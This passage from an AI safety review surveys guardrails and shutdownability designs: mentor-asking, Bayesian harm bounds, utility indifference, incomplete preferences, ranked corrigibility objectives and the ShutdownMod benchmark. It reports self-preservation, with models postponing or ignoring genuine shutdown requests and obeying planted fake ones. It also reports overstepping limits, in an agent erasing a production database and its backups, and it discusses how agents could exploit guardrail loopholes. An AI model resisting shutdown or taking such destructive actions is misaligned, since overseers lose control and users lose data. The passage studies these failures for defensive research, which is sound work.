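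The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the policies in a class can produce every combination of two possible answers. The class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than x metres" has a VC dimension of 1, because no value of x makes a car brake for a distant obstacle but not for a near one. When the VC dimension is finite and situations aren't too concentrated in a few places, the following algorithm works:

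1. The agent makes a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them all the same weight.
2. At each step, it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability and reduces the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
3. If it didn't ask, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action the policy recommends.
4. It looks for a sufficiently similar past situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If it finds one, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

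The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check for similar situations limits the damage from each one. If n numbers describe a situation, Theorem 5.2 limits regret to a multiple of T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T. Both this limit and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as T grows. If an adversary chooses the situations freely, the same result holds as long as the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of simplicity.

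An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not achieve much. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states, permanent consequences and no resets. They define regret by comparing the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts separately. Many earlier definitions covered only the states the agent had reached, so an agent that had already caused a catastrophe could still count as doing as well as possible.

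Plaut and colleagues first show that any algorithm that learns well when it sees the right answer after every step still learns well when it sees only a random sample of the answers. They then add the check for similar situations, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. Finally, they prove that such an agent reaches states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor, so it gets nearly as much reward. Theorem 10 limits both the lost reward and the number of questions to roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

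Both totals grow more slowly than T, but only just when n is large. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Share of steps spent asking in a run of a million steps | Length of run needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

These are upper limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of demonstrations collected in advance could improve them considerably. The mentor's safety also limits the agent's. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, and the theorem guarantees the agent little more than that.

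This agent copies the mentor instead of searching for high-scoring plans, so optimized miscalibration would most likely enter through its measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent computes distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. The CoinRun agent's internal encoding apparently left out the coin, so a level with the coin in the wrong place could look entirely familiar in that encoding.

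### How many theories deserve a veto?

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks another agent's actions without needing a mentor. The paper compares it to a committee whose members all have different theories that fit the evidence. One member is correct, but nobody knows which. If every member has a veto, the committee can never approve an action that the correct member would reject, whereas under majority rule the others could outvote the one person who foresees a disaster.

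The guardrail chooses which theories to keep by the same rule as the imitator, using α and the posterior ranking. It calculates how likely the proposed action is to cause harm under each kept theory, and blocks the action if the highest figure is above a threshold C. Let w be the prior probability of the true theory and δ the failure rate that the designers will accept. Proposition 4.5 states that if α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

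P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | kept theory)

for every action at every time.

Suppose w is 0.001 and δ is 5%. The proof tracks 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. This number starts at 1,000, and its expected value never rises as evidence comes in. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20,000, which is 20 times its starting value. So there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior always stays above 0.00005.

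Every theory with a posterior above 0.00005 must therefore keep its veto, because any of them could be the true one. Nearly 20,000 theories could exceed that threshold at once. The table shows how this might affect harmless actions if the kth most probable theory has a posterior of 0.61/k² and each theory wrongly vetoes 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others.

| Accepted failure rate | Lowest posterior with a veto | Theories with a veto | Harmless actions blocked |
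|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0005 | 34 | 29% |
| 5% | 0.00005 | 110 | 67% |
| 0.5% | 0.000005 | 348 | 97% |

The agent would lose fewer actions if the theories tended to assign high risk to the same ones. Averaging the risk over the theories would also block far fewer actions, since a theory with a posterior of 0.0001 can raise the average by at most 0.01 percentage points. But that theory could be the true one, and the average would then barely reflect the risk it predicts.

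More evidence removes some needless vetoes, but not the ones that come from theories that differ only about things that haven't happened yet. Bengio and colleagues give the example of two theories, one about whether harm occurs and the other about whether the system records harm. While the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish them. If someone tampers with the records, the evidence will favour the wrong theory. A guardrail that keeps both theories can still block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

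They tested the guardrail on an agent that chose repeatedly among ten slot machines. Each machine had some of ten possible features, and its average payout was the number of its features on a hidden list. The agent knew each machine's features but not the list. If a payout was too high, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the most profitable machines were also the most dangerous. All 1,024 possible lists were equally probable at the start, so the true theory had a prior very close to the 0.001 in the example.

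Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. A guardrail with α near 1 rarely blocked anything, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. A guardrail with α in between did about as well as one that averaged over the theories. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 5% would require α below 0.00005, which is towards the values at which the guardrail blocks almost everything.

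The threshold C also has to account for how many actions the agent takes. With C at 10%, even a guardrail that used the true list allowed many actions that caused explosions. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Scheme | Where the truth must be | What the mentor must do | What the system must calculate exactly |
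|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs | Among its world models | Never cause the event, even in situations the agent created | Probabilities of its world models, and the best plan |
| Imitator | Among its models of the demonstrator | Behave acceptably | Ranking of its models |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations | In a known class of mentor policies | Be safe almost all the time | Distance to past situations |
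| Harm bound | Among its theories | Nothing | Posterior, and the most alarming theory it keeps |

If designers include every computable hypothesis, they must give up exact calculation, but a shorter list may leave out the truth. Priors over human values have the same problem. An agent that asks its mentor for help in unfamiliar situations can avoid Bayesian inference, but it needs a reliable measure of similarity between situations and a simple enough mentor.

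It may be easier to find a good mentor, at least in fields that already have competent people, such as medicine and driving. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI there. But the coin example shows that a mentor's good record in ordinary situations isn't enough, since the agent may hand over to the mentor in situations the mentor would never have reached alone.

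### When a network replaces the exact calculation

The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues could withstand an agent that searches for a way around it. With 95% probability, it holds for every action at once, so it holds for whichever action a search selects. A trained network that estimates the bound accurately for most actions doesn't provide that protection. The paper lists as an open problem how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

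Approximation may also make the guardrail underestimate harm. The guardrail has to find the most alarming theory among those it keeps, and an incomplete search can miss it. Even if the harm calculation for each theory were perfect, any error from the search would make the estimate too low. If an agent proposes many actions, the ones that get through would tend to be those for which the guardrail missed the most alarming theory.

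*CORA* (2026) offers a practical substitute, a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the system compares the score with a threshold that developers set by conformal methods to keep harm within a chosen budget. Training weights harmful examples more heavily so that the model misses fewer of them. CORA is much easier to run than a search over theories, and its threshold can allow for some distribution shift. But its guarantee, like other conformal guarantees, holds only on average, and an agent trained to get past the scoring model could produce actions quite unlike those in the calibration data.

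LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, accepts that a trained estimator will make mistakes and instead tries to ensure that training doesn't select for dangerous ones (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). Its Predictor estimates the Bayesian posterior for statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. As a guardrail, it estimates how much an answer or action would raise the risk of harm compared with abstaining, and the system withholds the answer or action if that increase exceeds a threshold.

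Their main theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the risk of a given harm above a set level even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

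These figures are invented, and LawZero hasn't measured the real ones. R_shell may be small because a serious plot would require the Predictor to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which few Predictors would do by chance, and C_bad may be small because nothing in training rewards causing harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C_bad instead of proving one. The paper also gives requirements for preparing the training data, but not a complete method.

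The theorem addresses optimized miscalibration that arises in the Predictor's own training. It doesn't address errors caused by too little data or computing power, so it wouldn't cover an accident like the one at PocketOS, which resulted from a single mistaken command. It also leaves out adversarial questions and the safety of agents built around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest handling approximation errors with conservative margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large. If an agent keeps proposing actions until one passes, these margins would have to grow with the number of proposals, as in any wide search.

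## Can shutdown be secured without relying on the agent's uncertainty?

A trained network can estimate harm well on average but still be confidently wrong about the action an optimizer picks. Some researchers have therefore tried to design agents that accept shutdown no matter how confident they are in their plans. These designs either remove the agent's incentive to resist or require it to ask humans regardless of what it believes.

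### Compensating the agent for shutdown

The oldest shutdown design that doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty is utility indifference. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI analysed it in their 2015 paper on corrigibility. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a correcting term in the agent's utility function that keeps the expected utility of shutting down equal to that of staying on.

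Let V be the expected utility of carrying on, S the expected utility of shutting down, and q the probability that someone presses the switch. If the agent receives V − S as compensation for a press, its expected utility is

(1 − q) × V + q × (S + V − S) = V

The probability q has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Suppose an AI expects to make 100 paperclips if it carries on and none if it is shut down. The switch has a 90% chance of being pressed, and blocking it would use up one paperclip's worth of wire. Without compensation, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and blocking it is worth 99. With compensation, leaving it alone is worth 100, so the AI doesn't block it.

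This holds even if the AI's estimate is badly wrong. An AI that mistakenly expects 1,000 paperclips receives compensation of 1,000, so the error cancels. But the compensation has to match the estimate almost exactly. If a separate network calculated the compensation as 95 instead of 100, leaving the switch alone would be worth 95.5, and the AI would block the switch. If the network calculated 105, the AI would gain by getting someone to press it.

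The formula also makes the agent plan as though nobody will ever press the switch. If the switch breaks, the AI won't give up even one paperclip to repair it, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists a tendency to repair safety measures among the original requirements for corrigibility. If a successor takes slightly fewer resources to build without a switch, the AI leaves the switch out. An indifferent agent moving a database might also choose an order of work that saves a minute but leaves half the records unreadable if someone interrupts it. The same assumption explains why utility indifference succeeded only under a narrow condition in Carey's games.

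### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Only an agent with complete preferences needs the exact balance. When such an agent has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one of them creates a preference. People often don't behave like this. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes choices that no set of utility numbers can represent. Someone picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still picks at random when the mint comes with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint.

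Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent may strongly prefer a one-hour run that makes more paperclips to one that makes fewer, but it has no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run, however many paperclips each produces. In his example, an agent that wants only paperclips can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown unlikely.

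| Choice | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because resisting has the higher expected value, 1.8 rather than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of time it might run. Resisting is worse whether the agent stops early or late, so it allows shutdown. The proof also assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone who likes every flavour equally won't bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel.

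The agent's estimate of when it will stop doesn't affect this choice, as long as it gives every length some probability, so the design depends much less on calibration than the off-switch game does. The agent's goal doesn't have to be a good one either. But the proof covers only cases where resisting shutdown makes the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. Suppose the agent is wrongly certain that a monitoring program wastes computing power and that deleting it would yield one more paperclip at every length. The agent would delete the program, and people would lose their off switch, even though the agent didn't want to run for longer. This can happen even when the agent's beliefs are true, because an agent that can use stolen computing power may gain at every length by escaping its operators.

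### Training an agent not to mind

To train this pattern, Cullen and colleagues have an agent face the same situation many times without remembering its earlier choices, and reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same length. In round i, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is what the agent achieved, m is the most it could have achieved at the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the second round's reward is multiplied by about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and by about 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by picking a length at random and then achieving as much as it can at that length.

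A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models trained on multiple-choice questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo, then answered a new kind of question. In one, a speech draft scores 4 if the model stops early and 9 if it stops late. The model can raise the chance of stopping late from 40% to 70%, but if it does, it loses one point whether it stops early or late. Raising the chance would still increase its expected score from 6.0 to 6.5.

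| Average probability | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Pays to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |

The second row is more interesting because neither model was trained on those questions, yet both moved in the direction the theory predicts. After training, paying to delay shutdown was the most probable answer on at most 1% of questions. But an agent that samples its actions from these probabilities, as most do, would still pay to delay shutdown about 30% of the time, which is a lot for a safety property. The Llama model also became less likely to extend its run even when doing so improved its score at every length, so it may have learned to leave shutdown settings alone rather than the underlying principle.

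All of these were answers to written questions. Mythos 5 kept attacking in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would do harm, so a model's answers about shutdown may not reliably predict what it does during a task.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi's design, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of importance:

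1. Deference, which scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off.
2. Access to the off switch, with a penalty for changing the chance that it works.
3. Truthfulness, which scores +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution, with a penalty for actions that change what others could still achieve.
5. The task itself, which scores between −B and B.

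The agent maximizes a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for violating any of the other terms. Suppose the weights are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1, B is 1, and the smallest penalty for an irreversible side effect is 0.5. An agent that acts without permission then loses 80 points on deference and can gain at most 52 from truthfulness, caution and the task together.

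Theorem 1 states that with suitable weights, the best policy in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game is always to wait for approval, tell the truth and leave the switch as it was. This holds whatever each side knows and even if the person makes mistakes. The calibrated assistant that ran half of its code without asking would now ask about all of it, even when it was certain the code was good. The person's answers would be no better, however. The paper shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and the agent needs a supervisor who stops every action she expects to be worse than shutting down.

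Learned objectives contain errors, and Theorem 2 bounds the resulting probability of a breach. If the learned total is always within ε of the true one and the agent plans perfectly, that probability is at most 4Cε, where C depends on the gaps between the weights. In the example, C is about 0.4 and the total can reach about 100, so keeping the probability below one in 2,000 requires ε to be at most 0.0003.

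The theorem uses the largest error over every possible history, although the paper's abstract describes the error as a mean-squared average. If the deference objective scores even one unapproved action as waiting, the error is 80 points and the bound no longer excludes anything. An optimizer would favour that action over actually waiting, because it earns the full deference score and can also score higher on the task.

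Theorem 3 extends the result to several steps, but its conditions give it little practical use. The required gaps are possible only if the agent values a reward one step later at less than a ninth of a reward now. The limit on failure then includes a factor that exceeds 400 million after ten steps, so almost any error makes the limit useless. The paper's condition for showing that people benefit overall holds only if the agent earns the maximum task score every time and there is no error.

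The paper also considers an attacker who rewrites the agent, and proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these rules. Any computer program can be built into an agent that runs it and disables the off switch if the program finishes. Predicting whether that agent will misbehave requires predicting whether the program will finish, which Alan Turing proved no general method can do. It may still be possible to verify a particular, simple agent. An auditor can also check a limited number of steps, though the agent may misbehave later.

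### Learning when to ask

In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, an agent chooses whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. A control layer around an existing agent decides when to ask, without changing the agent's own goals. Neither side needs to be uncertain about what people want.

Their main theorem is that the person doesn't lose when the agent gains by acting more autonomously, provided that the two share a potential function and the person doesn't benefit from the questions themselves. Designers can meet both conditions by giving both sides the same reward, but the theorem is then nearly trivial, since whatever is better for one is better for the other by definition.

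In a second, more informative theorem, the shared reward subtracts a large penalty for any action listed as unsafe and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If some pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action, then one such pair has the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight without risking an unsafe action.

In the grid with lava, the penalties were 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so asking is worthwhile when the risk is above roughly 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The layer has to act as if it had estimated the risk correctly, though it never has to state an estimate. If it treats a dangerous step as safe, the person can't intervene. Training worked well in simulated tasks with software tools, where the layer asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. However, a language model played the person, and the researchers had decided in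 advance which steps were risky.

### What the designs give up

An agent with ranked objectives asks about every command. If each answer takes five minutes, as in the PocketOS example, a task with 100 commands needs more than eight hours of someone's attention. A well-calibrated uncertain agent would ask about only a few of those commands.

Always asking the supervisor is easier to defend when the agent is poorly calibrated. In the off-switch example where the supervisor errs 5% of the time, asking loses about 0.04 compared with acting if the true probability of harm is 0.1%, and saves about 0.43 if it is 5%. An agent that always asks therefore does better than one that always assumes 0.1% and acts if more than about 9% of decisions carry the 5% risk, not counting the supervisor's time.

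Incomplete preferences have a different drawback. Thorstad describes a small maze in which pressing a button extends the agent's run and lets it collect more coins. Thornley's agent presses the button only half the time, no matter how many coins the longer run offers. The loss therefore has no upper limit, and Thorstad calls it a high "safety tax". In the speech example, the agent would turn down the extra time even if a late draft scored 90 instead of 9. An agent in the off-switch game does not have this drawback, since it can value a longer run and still let a person refuse it.

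Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares an agent's performance only with the best possible at the length it chose. By that measure, their agents did 11% and 18% better in unfamiliar mazes than conventionally trained ones, perhaps because random choices reduce overfitting. Thornley argues that such agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but nobody has tested that yet. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier statement of the proposal, tentatively expects any absolute constraint like this to be crippling.

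The Oversight Game comes closest to asking selectively, as a well-calibrated agent would, but its layer still ended up asking at about 28% of steps in the lava grid. Overman and Bayati also give an upper limit on the performance lost to corrections. If each correction is worse than the original agent's choice by at most 0.1, and a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, the total loss is at most 10, which is as much as reaching the goal in that grid was worth.

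### Do these designs only move the problem?

Each design relieves the agent of doubting its goals, but something else then has to be right.

| Design | What must be right | A confident error that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The compensation, almost exactly | Compensation set a little too low |
| Incomplete preferences | The lack of preference in new situations, and the belief that resisting is costly | The off switch looks like a waste of resources |
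| Ranked objectives | The learned scores in every possible history | An unapproved action scored as waiting |
| Oversight Game | The list of unsafe actions, and the sense of where they might occur | A dangerous step that looks routine |

An early version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* largely concedes the point. It describes the remaining challenge as the ordinary problem of learning the objectives accurately from enough data, and says the risk of reward hacking depends on the quality of evaluation.

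Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give a formal reason to worry that a trained agent will avoid shutdown in new situations. Suppose an agent enters a state unlike any in training, where it can shut down or go on to n other states that it can keep returning to. For every goal that fits the training data and favours shutdown, swapping the rewards gives n others that fit equally well and favour carrying on. If n is 9, at least 90% of the goals that fit the data favour carrying on.

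Thorstad objects that this treats all those goals as equally likely to emerge from training, as if a person who had learned not to steal garden snakes had no idea whether to steal an albino one. Current models generalize much better than that, and the Qwen and Llama results are a small example. But better generalization only makes failure in new situations less likely, and an optimizer could exploit even one situation where the training didn't carry over.

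Shifting the problem to a new training target can still be progress if that target is easier to achieve. Thornley argues that a lack of preference about run length is simple and that trainers can reward it accurately, because they can always observe how long a run lasted. By contrast, whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. For example, an agent is allowed to avoid an early shutdown by pleasing its user, but not by manipulating her. This argument is good for incomplete preferences but weaker for objectives such as caution, which depend on predicting consequences. It remains a hypothesis, and Cullen and colleagues say that making the lack of preference robust could be as hard as alignment.

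Even recognizing a request to stop can be hard. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work and asked seven models to continue. In the main tests, a model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator. In other tests, it had no way to check, and some of the requests were fakes planted in files the model read. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

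| Model | Didn't comply, check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

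Without the check, models that readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey fakes, while Fable 5 and Qwen ignored nearly all the fakes but also many genuine requests. With the check, Fable 5 complied almost every time. The signature may not fully explain this result, since those tests also gave the models explicit instructions about shutdown. None of these models had the designs described above, but any agent that is supposed to stop on request faces the same problem of telling genuine requests from fakes.

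This supports Carey's case for relying on one small part that engineers can verify. A signature check is a short piece of code that needs no training and gives the same answer however confident the agent is. But the agent may still fail to comply after the check confirms a request. In replayed sessions with real developers, models failed to comply with 1.4% of requests, and 61% of those failures came after the check had confirmed the request. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it.

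Carey's hard-coded rule would close that gap by ending the process as soon as the signature is verified, without consulting the agent. The rule failed in his games when the robot could avoid the place where the switch worked, so it needs to run on something the agent can't reach or has no reason to avoid. Designs like Thornley's could help with the second condition. They would only have to remove the agent's motive for tampering, because the verified code would end the process, so a mistake in the agent's values would matter less.

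Someone also has to use a reliable switch in time. The agent at PocketOS erased the database and its backups in nine seconds, too fast for a shutdown order to stop it. Only a design that makes the agent ask first could have prevented this. Of the four designs, ranked objectives would have required the agent to ask however confident it was, provided it had learned that the deletion needed approval.
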